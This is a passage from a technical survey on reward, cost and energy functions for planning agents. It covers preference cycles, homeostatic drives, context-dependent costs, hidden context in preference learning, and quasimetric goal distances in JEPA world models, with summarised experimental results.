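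A planner with a world model partly avoids this restriction. The cross-entropy method only needs a score for each imagined trajectory, and that score can be the square of the number of bumps or the larger of two totals. The restriction returns when the agent replans, because each new plan starts from the present state and its score omits earlier bumps unless the state records them. It also applies to a critic, which has to predict future cost from the present state alone.

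Even the limit on average harm has a scalar solution if the state includes a coin toss and the reward favours action a on heads and action b on tails. The unique best policy then chooses action a half the time, but the designer had to know that the answer was 50% before writing the reward. A suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state, so someone who has already solved a problem can always write a reward for the solution. An objective is useful because it lets the agent find good behaviour that the designer hasn't worked out.

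### Cycles and gaps in human preferences

All of these representations assume that preferences are complete and transitive, but people's stated preferences often aren't. Bowling and colleagues treat cycles as incoherent and argue that irrational human behaviour is weak evidence about people's goals, because people can pursue a coherent goal badly. Coherence is desirable in an agent because one that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a could pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option it started with and less money.

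A cycle in one person's preferences may come from careless answers. An engineer can ask again, and if the cycle disappears, it was probably noise. But the majority preferences of three people can also form a cycle, even when each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose they rank three plans, from best to worst, as abc, bca and cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Asking them again won't change the result, because none of them has made a mistake.

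Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out what happens when engineers fit a scalar reward to such data. The standard model sets the difference between two rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. With win rates of 2/3, each difference should be log 2, so the differences around the cycle should add up to 3 log 2. For any scalar, they add up to zero:

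$$(r_a - r_b) + (r_b - r_c) + (r_c - r_a) = 0$$

The best compromise gives all three plans the same reward. That looks exactly like indifference, although everyone in the group has strong preferences.

A better representation doesn't remove the conflict and can expose more of it. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess error into a part from latents that merge responses people distinguish and a part from cycles that no scalar can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes, preferences among kinds of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, richer latents reduced the error from merging but increased the error from cycles. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. This shouldn't count as an argument for poor representations, because if the richer latent contains everything in the coarser one, an unrestricted reward network could do at least as well with it. The rise in total error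 must therefore come from restrictions on the network, its training or limited data.

A single careful person can also have intransitive preferences. Suppose someone compares three routes by speed, quiet and comfort, and picks whichever route wins on two of the three. If the routes' rankings on these criteria match the three voters' rankings, the choices form a cycle. This person needs a better rule, but the cycle also shows that they haven't settled how to trade the criteria off against each other, which an engineer will miss by treating the answers as noise around a single number.

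Incomplete preferences are harder to detect than cyclic ones, because people asked to choose will usually pick something. Someone who can't say whether a robot should favour privacy or safety may be indifferent, or may have no preference yet. If they are indifferent, making the private option slightly cheaper should make them choose it. If it doesn't, their preference is incomplete, and no single energy function can represent it, because any two numbers can be compared.

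Economists represent such preferences with a set of utility functions and count one option as better only when it scores higher on every function. A planner could use a set of energies in the same way, discarding any plan that ranks below the same alternative on every energy and asking a person about the rest. Asking takes people's time and doesn't help a robot that has to act at once. But with a single fitted energy, disagreement among the energies would show up only as a tie or a narrow win, and nothing would prompt the planner to ask.

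## Whether one number can follow a changing context

Preferences can also look inconsistent when they depend on something the energy leaves out. Someone might drink a glass of water at noon and refuse another five minutes later because they are no longer thirsty. Thirst is context here, a fact outside the scored outcome that changes how good the outcome is.

An energy E(y) assigns one number to each outcome y, while an energy E(y, c) assigns one number to each pair of an outcome y and a context c. The example of the two glasses of water rules out E(y), which would have to score identical glasses differently. It doesn't rule out E(y, c), which can score the same outcome differently in different contexts.

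### Thirst as a cost

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the value of food and water from the state of the body. Each internal variable, such as the water level or the temperature, has a set point h*. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the drop in drive:

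$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}, \qquad r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

H lists the levels of the variables, K lists the amounts by which the outcome changes them, and n and m are free parameters. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) calls the drive a "motivation" energy function. It is a planning cost because it is lowest where the organism is best off.

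With one variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Let the set point for water be 10. At level 4, drinking 3 units lowers the cost from 36 to 9. At level 9, the same drink raises it from 1 to 4, because the body ends up at 12. No function of the drink alone can make 3 units better than nothing in one case and worse in the other, but a function of the drink k and the level h can:

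$$E(k, h) = (h + k - 10)^2 = (10 - h)^2 + k^2 - 2k(10 - h)$$

Without the last term, which multiplies the drink by the thirst, the energy would be one function of the drink plus another of the level. A change in level would then shift the energies of all drinks equally and leave their order unchanged.

One need can also be context for another. Without hunger, the drink at level 4 earns a reward of 27. If the body is also 6 units short of food, the same drink lowers the drive from √(6⁴ + 6⁴) ≈ 50.9 to √(3⁴ + 6⁴) ≈ 37.1 and earns only 13.8. According to Yoshida and colleagues, experimenters have observed such competition between needs in behaviour. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the appetite for salt.

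Keramati and Gutkin also interpret the drive as the negative log-probability of finding the organism in a given state. As in active inference, this probability expresses a preference rather than a forecast, since dehydration is likely after a day in the desert but still bad.

### What counts as the outcome

The thirst example needs a context only if the outcome is the drink itself. If the outcome is the water level after drinking, the cost (level − 10)² gives each outcome one number. A planner with a world model normally scores predicted states, so it handles this kind of context automatically, as long as the predicted state includes the water level (or, for a robot, the battery charge).

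Some facts affect only an agent's predictions. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a signal before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was significant on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns the same response although its cost depends only on temperature. The signal matters because it predicts cold, so it belongs in the agent's expectations and not in its cost.

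If designers may add any fact to the description of an outcome, no example can refute the claim that one number per outcome is enough. The claim can be tested in practice only once they specify which facts the energy function takes as input. A planner can then fail because a relevant fact is missing from that input, even though a suitable function that includes it exists in principle.

### Context as an input

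The most direct method is to give the energy function the context as an extra input. Dai and Du point out that a joint energy over several variables also defines a conditional distribution when some are held fixed, and only the partition function changes. A network trained on pairs of outcomes and contexts can therefore rank outcomes in any context it receives.

*AnySafe*, a safety filter that takes an image of the state to avoid, computes a safety value V(z; z_c) from the robot's current latent z and the image's latent z_c. During training, the researchers draw random images from the world model's dataset and treat each one as the forbidden state, so a single network learns to avoid many states.

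In a simulated driving task, a car started from 250 positions from which it could still avoid the forbidden region. The car stayed out in 92.4% of trials with *AnySafe* and 90.8% with a filter trained on one fixed region, so the flexible filter was no less safe in this test. A second test used a real robot arm that sweeps objects across a table, and compared *AnySafe* with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region. When the forbidden region lay between two of these, *AnySafe* detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. But the method assumes that the world model saw the forbidden image during training.

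### Context as a change of weights

Context can also change the weights of fixed cost terms, which LeCun's configurator is designed to do. The thirst cost can be written this way. At a given water level h, (10 − h)² is the same for every drink, so the planner can leave it out and rank drinks of k units by k² − wk, where w = 2(10 − h). The weight w is 12 at level 4 and 2 at level 9. A three-unit drink therefore scores −27 at level 4 and 3 at level 9, which match the changes in cost found earlier.

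Weights are less flexible than a general input, because changing them doesn't help when no term measures what matters. If no term measures noise, for example, changing the weights can't add a penalty for noise outside a room where a baby is asleep.

### Context as part of the state

When the context is the agent's own past, designers can add a record of it to the state. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) do this for requirements on long-run averages, including some that no fixed reward can express. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions and can't stay at the base for two steps in a row. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at the base.

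Suppose the base earns a reward of 1 per step and the regions earn λ₁ and λ₂. No fixed weights produce the required behavior, just as none did for the robot that must take a quiet route on half of its trips. The agent spends too little time in the regions if both weights are below 1, stays in one region if either is above 1, and has no reason to prefer one policy over another if both equal 1.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the weights vary. They add λ₁ and λ₂ to the state and train one policy to maximise the weighted reward for every setting of the weights. While the agent operates, it updates each weight after every short period:

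$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(c_i - f_i)\right)$$

Here f_i is the fraction of the period that the agent spent in region i, c_i is the required fraction and η is a step size. With η = 0.5, a period spent entirely elsewhere raises a region's weight by 0.17, and a period spent entirely in the region lowers it by up to 0.33. The weight tracks how far the agent has fallen behind over time and, much like thirst, grows until it changes the agent's behaviour.

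The agent keeps switching between policies that each fail the requirements but together meet them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the average reward comes within a small margin of the best possible. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy exceeds every requirement. In a simulation where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

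Including the weights in the state also makes the agent respond faster. A standard method that adjusts one policy while the weights change has to relearn its behaviour after each change. In the three-state example, this method took about 8,000 rollouts to switch after a weight crossed 1, whereas the policy that received the weights as input switched immediately. However, a guarantee about averages still allows long periods of neglect.

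For a limit on total harm, the extra variable can be the harm so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this total to the state and reduces the reward when the total exceeds the limit.

Researchers disagree on how large the penalty should be. An earlier method makes it infinite once the budget runs out, to prevent all violations. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) instead uses the drop in a potential, a function of the running total. This has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's drop in drive, and it keeps the penalty bounded, as the paper's proofs about learning require.

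### Who sets the context

A context-dependent energy can be correct and still leave another module to work out what the user prefers. In an extreme case, the context c is the action the user would like best, and the energy is 0 for that action and 1 for all others. This energy ranks the user's favourite first in every context, but the module that supplies c must already have identified that favourite.

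How much of the problem moves from the cost function to the configurator depends on whether someone can check the context without already knowing the right action. A sensor can measure the water level, and a timer can record how long an agent has spent in a region. But deciding whether a delivery is urgent enough to justify disturbing patients requires a judgement about what matters. A configurator that learns to make that judgement needs training and testing as careful as the cost function's.

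The picture a user gives *AnySafe* sets only part of the context. A picture of chocolates at the edge of a table doesn't show whether the problem is the chocolates, the brush or the lighting, so a small network called a projector, trained on the positions of the relevant objects, determines which similarities count. Without the projector, the share of safe trials in the driving task fell from 92.4% to 83.6%. When the filter received only the projector's output for both the current state and the forbidden one, the share fell to 50.4%, because the projector had discarded the car's heading. The filter needs the full latent to predict danger, even though position alone defines the forbidden region.

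The researchers also decide what counts as too close to the forbidden position by labelling pairs of car positions as similar. When they labelled positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of each other as similar, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively. A user who supplies only the picture cannot control this distance.

The agent itself may also be able to change the context. Compare the thirst cost with a version that counts only the change caused by the drink:

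$$E(k, h) = (h + k - 10)^2, \qquad E'(k, h) = (h + k - 10)^2 - (h - 10)^2$$

At any level, the two energies rank all drinks in the same order, so no record of what people drink at each level can show which energy is correct. But E′ gives a drink of 3 units an energy of −27 at level 4 and of 3 at level 9, so an agent at level 9 that minimises E′ has a reason to make itself thirsty first. Training an energy on choices made within each context can easily produce E′, and the error will appear only when the agent has some control over the context.

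Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by counting every change in drive, including the change from getting thirsty. Falling from level 9 to level 4 costs 35, which is more than the 27 that the drink earns. They also prove that the agent must discount future rewards. Writing D_t for the drive at step t and γ for the discount factor, one can rearrange the total reward as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

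For γ below 1, maximising this reward is the same as minimising the discounted sum of future drives. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last drives. An agent that falls from level 10 to level 1 and then recovers would lose 81 and regain 81, so it would have no reason to avoid the episode. A planner that adds up the drive itself at every step would have a reason, because time spent at level 1 raises the total.

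### One summed drive or several separate ones

An agent with several needs can add their rewards together and learn one value from the total, or it can learn a separate value for each need and add those values when it chooses an action. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared these designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a simulated grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner.

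The agent sees the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level starts at 0.5, has a set point of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step unless the agent is near the matching resource. The agent has 30,000 steps to learn, with no resets. One version has a single network that learns from the drop in the combined drive, while the other has four smaller networks that each learn from the drop in one drive. Both versions have about 1.09 million parameters and receive the same inputs.

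The single network needed a carefully tuned period of random exploration, and its performance improved as the researchers lengthened that period. The four networks needed almost no random exploration to match or outperform the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also serves as exploration for the others. For example, when hunger leads the agent to one corner, the network for water also learns what is there.

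Halfway through training, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value that neither agent had encountered. The agent with four networks kept its other three levels steady, but the change disturbed the single-network agent's other levels, which didn't clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain part of this second result. Dulberg and colleagues use n = 4 and m = 2, so each separate drive is a squared deviation, d². The combined drive is the square root of the sum of the d⁴, so one large deviation dominates the others. Suppose one level moves from 2 units below its set point to 1 while the others are at their set points. The reward is 3 under either design. If the fourth level is stuck 15 units too high, the same improvement still earns the separate network 3, but it earns the single network only about 0.03. Errors in the network's value estimates can easily hide such a small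 reward. A fairer test would use the sum of the squared deviations as the single network's drive.

The later journal study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), used a variety of environments and also found that separate drives improved exploration and made agents more robust to change. Modular agents coped better as the number of conflicting needs grew, which the study attributes partly to more efficient representations.

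In the 2022 design, the agent adds the four networks' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total, so these results don't show that an agent needs more than one number to choose. The experiments favour keeping the needs separate during learning and adding their values only when the agent chooses. Separate values also allow the trade-off between needs to be changed later, as Vamplew and colleagues want. However, each network learns its values as if it alone would choose all the later actions, so their sum is only an approximation.

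### Context that the learner cannot see

An energy can't respond to a fact that isn't in its inputs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a fact hidden context if it influences the human choices that the model learns from. It may be who made the choice, the day of the week or the criterion the person applied. If engineers record which drinks people chose but not how thirsty they were, thirst is hidden context.

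Suppose 60% of people rank three plans A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers B to C. The majority preferences have no cycle, so a single energy function could represent them by ranking the plans A, B, C.

The standard method of fitting a reward to comparisons gives a different order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, it ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the others. Adding up the shares instead of averaging them gives the same order:

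| Plan | Share against the other plans | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 against A, 0 against B | 0.4 |

The fitted model ranks B first because everyone prefers it to C. It predicts that about 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But the result depends on which options are compared. If the engineers had left out C, A would have won, even though C is nobody's first choice. People can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer A falsely rank B last, the totals become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, so A wins. If the model received the context as an input, it could learn to choose A for one group and B for the other.

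Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2. If the 20% gain only 2 units, mentioning it lowers average utility by 0.4. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can always find the option with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that the standard method does rank options by average utility when the hidden context acts like independent noise of the same kind on every option.

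A partial remedy is to train models to predict a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single value. One test of this approach used comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the models received no label showing which criterion applied. The test measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

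| Model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single value, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single value, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single value, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the average of their distributions was worse than using a single value. The improvement came from ranking them by the low end of their distributions (the 1% quantile), which penalises answers that score well on one criterion and badly on the other. The quantile is still one number, but it reflects the disagreement between the criteria.

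A cautious rule of this kind depends on how results compare across contexts, and as with the two thirst costs, comparisons within each context don't determine that. Suppose the students who need the grant gain 20 from reading about it and get 0 otherwise. The worst result of mentioning it is then −1, for the wealthier students, and the worst result of silence is 0, so the rule favors silence. If the students who need the grant instead get 0 from reading about it and lose 20 from silence, every comparison within a context stays the same, but the worst result of silence is now −20, so the rule favors mentioning the grant.

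## Whether distance in a learned representation measures the cost of reaching a goal

A joint-embedding planner usually measures cost as the distance between the predicted latent and the goal latent, so this cost also depends on a context, the goal. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences and recommends Euclidean distance for both simulated navigation and real manipulation. Neither formula accounts for how the robot moves. A planner can rely on them only if the goal is easy to reach from the states whose latents lie close to the goal's.

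### Similar views on both sides of a wall

In TwoRoom, a task much like Two Rooms, the planner steers a dot. Pictures of the dot just left and just right of the wall look almost the same, but the path between the two positions through the doorway may be long. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* studied two navigation tasks of this kind by rendering a ball at every legal position and comparing each latent with the goal's, so prediction errors could not affect the result. Latent distance was often informative near the goal, but farther away it could favour a similar-looking position across a wall. A plan that starts towards the doorway then scores worse than one that makes no useful progress, unless the planner predicts far enough ahead to include the ball coming out on the other side.

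*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often LeWorldModel reached goals at different distances in TwoRoom. It reached 91% of goals that were 25 recorded steps away, 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. In every failed episode, the dot got stuck far from the goal, in a region where the cost was lower than in its surroundings. For one goal, the paper also compares the cost of each position with the length of the shortest path to the goal. The rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map.

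Better predictions didn't improve planning in an experiment by You and colleagues. When they ran every candidate plan in the simulator, so that the planner knew each outcome exactly, the planner succeeded in 19% of trials at 75 steps, compared with 24% when it used the learned predictor on the same trials.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same fault in another copy of LeWorldModel. The average latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. Moving away from a distant goal can therefore lower the cost, and in 26 of 37 failures the dot finished farther from the goal than it started. Among pairs of positions equally far apart, the cost was about 4% lower when the wall lay between them. Yet a linear readout recovered the dot's position from the same latents with an average error of 1.7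 units, so the encoder preserves the position but the distance formula uses it poorly.

### Why accurate prediction doesn't fix the distances

A predictor can compensate for any invertible linear change to its latents, so a model that predicts perfectly can still do so after the change. Some of these changes, such as rotations, preserve all distances, but most don't. If the current state is at (0, 0) and two goals are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first goal is nearer. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4 moves the first goal to (4, 0), making the second goal nearer. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that such a change can reverse the order of any two goals that don't lie on the same line through the current state, and can make the ratio of their distances arbitrarily large.

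A regulariser can constrain the distances between latents without fully determining them. SIGReg's target, a standard Gaussian, rules out stretching the latent space in one direction. But rotating each latent around the centre by an angle that depends on its radius leaves the Gaussian unchanged and still alters the distances between latents at different radii. LeWorldModel, which trains with SIGReg, still has the misleading low spots in TwoRoom.

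### The way down and the way back

Even a distance fitted directly to effort goes wrong if it is symmetric and effort isn't. Suppose that dropping from a ledge costs 1 and climbing back costs 20. A symmetric distance gives both trips the same value d, with a total squared error of

$$(d - 1)^2 + (d - 20)^2$$

which is lowest at d = 10.5. This overstates the drop by 9.5 and understates the climb by 9.5.

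Both errors can make the planner choose the worse state. If the goal is on the ground below the ledge, the planner prefers a spot on the ground 5 away to the top of the ledge, which is actually 1 away. If the goal is on the ledge, it prefers the spot directly below, where the remaining cost is 20, to a point on a ramp where the remaining cost is 12. The value of 10.5 also assumes equal numbers of drops and climbs in the data. With ten drops for every climb, the best d is about 2.7, far below the true cost of climbing, which is 20.

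A quasimetric removes the requirement of symmetry. It is a function d that satisfies

$$d(x, x) = 0, \qquad d(x, y) \ge 0, \qquad d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$$

The last condition is the triangle inequality. Cost-to-go, taken over all pairs of start and goal, meets these conditions if no step has a negative cost. An agent already at the goal has a cost-to-go of zero. The lowest-cost path from x to y followed by the lowest-cost path from y to z is itself a path from x to z, so the lowest cost from x to z can't exceed the sum of the two. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, also prove the converse, that every quasimetric is the cost-to-go of some decision problem.

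The argument assumes optimal behaviour. If an agent's usual route from A to C has a cost of 10, but its usual routes from A to B and from B to C have costs of 2 and 3, its costs violate the triangle inequality. LeCun's critic learns from past behaviour, so it may not be a quasimetric.

### Energies defined by the cheapest path

In February 2026 Kobanda and Radji (2026), in *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces*, asked when the energy of a JEPA would behave like a cost-to-go. Their answer is that it should be an intrinsic energy, the least total effort over all admissible paths γ from x to y:

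$$E(x, y) = \inf_{\gamma:\, x \to y} \int_0^T L(\gamma(t), \dot{\gamma}(t))\, dt$$

L is the effort of moving through a state at a given velocity, and the energy is infinite if no admissible path exists. The proof of the triangle inequality repeats the argument about trips, with a small allowance because a cheapest path may not exist. Choose a path from x to y and another from y to z, each within ε of the least possible effort. Joining them gives

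$$E(x, z) \le E(x, y) + E(y, z) + 2\varepsilon$$

for every positive ε, so the inequality also holds without the last term.

The proof relies on two assumptions. Closure means that joining two admissible paths gives another admissible path, and additivity means that the effort of the joined path is the sum of the two efforts. Both can fail when the state omits relevant information. A robot whose battery lasts 10 kilometres can make either of two 6-kilometre trips but not both in a row, which breaks closure. Additivity fails if bumps into the furniture count as effort and each one adds more than the last. Adding the battery charge to the state fixes the first example, and adding the number of bumps fixes the second.

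Kobanda and Radji don't claim that trained JEPAs have intrinsic energies, and there are good reasons to think that ordinary ones don't. The prediction error is near zero for any transition the model predicts well, whether it is a drop or a climb. Adding up this compatibility energy along a path therefore measures how implausible the path is, not how much effort it takes. The squared distance that planners minimise isn't a quasimetric either, because it violates the triangle inequality. For latents at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

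They also prove that no symmetric energy can represent one-way reachability if the energy is finite exactly when the second state is reachable from the first. If y is reachable from x, then E(x, y) is finite. By symmetry E(y, x) is also finite, so x is reachable from y. The result applies to a ledge that nobody can climb, but not to the ledge with a climb costing 20, because there both trips are possible and both energies are finite. It also doesn't show that an asymmetric energy will learn the right values, or that a planner with a symmetric one will fail. The world model can still predict that the robot won't get up the ledge, so the symmetric distance does harm only when the planner uses it to estimate what remains to be done at the end of the plan.

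### Learning a quasimetric from transitions

Kobanda and Radji take the link between cost-to-go and quasimetrics from quasimetric reinforcement learning, the method of Wang and colleagues. A network whose architecture guarantees the triangle inequality learns a distance d by solving

$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}\left[d(s, g)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s, s') \le \text{cost of each observed transition } s \to s'$$

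The method pushes all pairs of states as far apart as the observed transitions allow. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. If the data contain transitions from A to B at cost 2, from B to C at cost 3 and from A to C at cost 10, the triangle inequality limits d(A, C) to 5, and the maximisation raises it to 5. Wang and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true cost-to-go if the data cover the environment and the network is flexible enough.

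The test used the mountain-car task, where gravity makes driving uphill take much more effort than driving downhill. All the methods learned from the same random driving data. In the table, 100 is the score of a planner that uses the true dynamics.

| Method | Top of the hill | Nine different goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasimetric reinforcement learning | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| Same objective, symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
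| Q-learning, unrestricted network | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning, quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |

Symmetry did no harm when the only goal was the hilltop. This is expected because the cost-to-go to one fixed goal can be any function of the starting state, and a symmetric function of two states can match it. Symmetry becomes a limitation when the agent must reach many goals and travel in both directions. In the last row, most of the benefit came from the quasimetric network rather than the new objective, although Wang and colleagues found that combining that network with Q-learning did much worse on harder robot tasks.

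In simulated mazes with random goals, the same planner scored 60.7 with the learned quasimetric and 21.5 with the true dynamics but no quasimetric. A policy trained on the quasimetric scored 162.9, so the planner was far from the best way to choose actions, even with the quasimetric.

The method assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Suppose a jump costs 1 and reaches the ledge one time in ten, and a failed jump leaves the robot where it was. Reaching the ledge takes ten jumps on average, so the expected cost is 10. But a single recorded success is a transition with a cost of 1, so the constraint limits the learned distance to at most 1. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) handles uncertain outcomes during planning by sampling several futures for each plan and averaging their quasimetric distances to the goal. This matters when an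 action is hard to undo. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that a recent method that learns quasimetrics from several steps at a time can be sensitive to errors in its structural assumptions.

### Reshaping the latents

The most direct way to bring this into a JEPA is to train the encoder until distances between latents match the cost-to-go. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, from January 2026, does this with implicit Q-learning. It defines the value of a state as the negative distance from its latent to the goal's, and assigns a cost of 1 to each step spent away from the goal. The loss compares each state's value with the value of the next state, and penalises underestimates much more than overestimates. If a state led once to a total cost of 2 and once to 10, ordinary regression would estimate its cost as 6, while weighting the two kinds of error 9 to 1 would give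 2.8. The encoder thus learns from the better continuations in the data, even though the recorded actions were random.

The tests used a room divided by a wall with a door, and mazes with layouts that weren't in the training data. The table gives the share of successful plans.

| Training of the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction, with a variance and covariance regulariser | 55% | 89% | 54% |
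| Value, Euclidean distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value and prediction together, quasimetric | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The quasimetric was the best choice in all three settings. It beat Euclidean distance even where the true cost is the same in both directions, so the gain isn't evidence that asymmetry mattered. The paper suggests that the quasimetric makes the network more expressive. Adding the prediction loss made results worse, which suggests that latents good for prediction differ partly from those good for measuring cost.

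Distant goals remain hard because the method discounts future costs. With a discount of 0.98 per step, moving one step closer changes the value by about 0.82 when the goal is ten steps away, but by less than 0.02 when it is 200 steps away. Small errors in the network can easily outweigh a difference that small.

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *GeoWorld*, change the space instead. They map the latents of V-JEPA 2 into a ball with hyperbolic geometry, where the distance between points x and y is

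$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,\mathrm{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2c\,\|x - y\|^2}{(1 - c\|x\|^2)(1 - c\|y\|^2)}\right)$$

and c sets the curvature. Distances grow quickly towards the edge of the ball, so the geometry resembles a tree. With c = 1, take two points at radius 0.9 in perpendicular directions. The direct distance is 5.2, and the detour through the centre is 5.9, only 13% longer. In flat space the detour would be 41% longer. This might suit tasks with branching stages.

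In the tests, the model had to choose the steps of everyday tasks, such as replacing a memory chip, from pictures or video clips of the start and the finish. A plan counted as a success only if it matched the recorded sequence exactly. With video clips and the largest models, success on three-step plans rose from 50.2% to 51.7% on the CrossTask dataset and from 42.7% to 45.3% on COIN. On six-step plans from CrossTask, it rose from 16.9% to 18.3%. The gains are small, and matching a recording doesn't test whether the distance measures effort.

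Hyperbolic distance is also symmetric, so in GeoWorld the distance is the same for taking the shell off as for putting it back on. GeoWorld's training includes a penalty for violating the triangle inequality, but hyperbolic distance always obeys that inequality. By the paper's formula, the penalty is therefore always zero and can't have produced the gains.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) takes a third approach. It keeps the planner's Euclidean distance and calibrates the latents during training so that this distance better reflects selected differences in the task state.

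### Learning a directed cost from the order of events

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, which they first posted as *Temporal-Distance JEPA*, keep LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor and train a separate cost alongside them:

$$d(z_s, z_g) = \|\phi(z_s) - \phi(z_g)\| + \max_k \max\left(0,\; \psi_k(z_s) - \psi_k(z_g)\right)$$

The networks φ and ψ extract features from a latent. The first part is symmetric and the second is not. This form can represent the ledge exactly. If the symmetric part is 1 and a single feature ψ is 19 on the ground and 0 on the ledge, the distance is 1 + 19 = 20 for the climb and 1 + 0 = 1 for the drop.

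The training signal is the number of steps between two frames of the same recording. If a robot took 12 steps from one frame to a later one, the cost between them should be about 12. This is an upper limit on the true cost-to-go, since the robot may have taken more steps than it needed. A second loss term raises the cost between frames from different recordings, and a third trains the predictor over as many steps as the planner looks ahead. The steps are counted only forward in time, so a recording of a drop doesn't show how many steps it would take to climb back up.

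Bai and Xiong compared the learned cost with plain latent distance on the same trained model, with goals 25 steps away. The Reacher task uses a two-link arm, and in the Cube task a robot arm moves a block.

| Task | LeWorldModel, plain distance | Progress-JEPA, plain distance | Progress-JEPA, learned cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom | 97.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Reacher | 96.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
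| PushT | 83.6% | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| Cube | 68.0% | 82.2% | 77.0% |

The first two tasks left little room for improvement at this range. The rank correlations in TwoRoom are better evidence for the learned cost. Its correlation with the true number of steps was 0.71, compared with 0.28 for plain distance on the same model. But straight-line distance between the true positions reached 0.81, even though it ignores the wall.

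### Where plain distance still wins

On PushT, the learned cost scored 17 points lower than plain latent distance, even though it had a higher rank correlation with the number of steps between frames (0.91 against 0.79). Nearly all of its failures came after the robot had touched the block. Of 50 episodes, about 14 failed at that stage with the learned cost and 6 with plain distance. A step count roughly measures progress through the task, but lining up a block takes small corrections, and latent distance seems to preserve the fine geometry they require.

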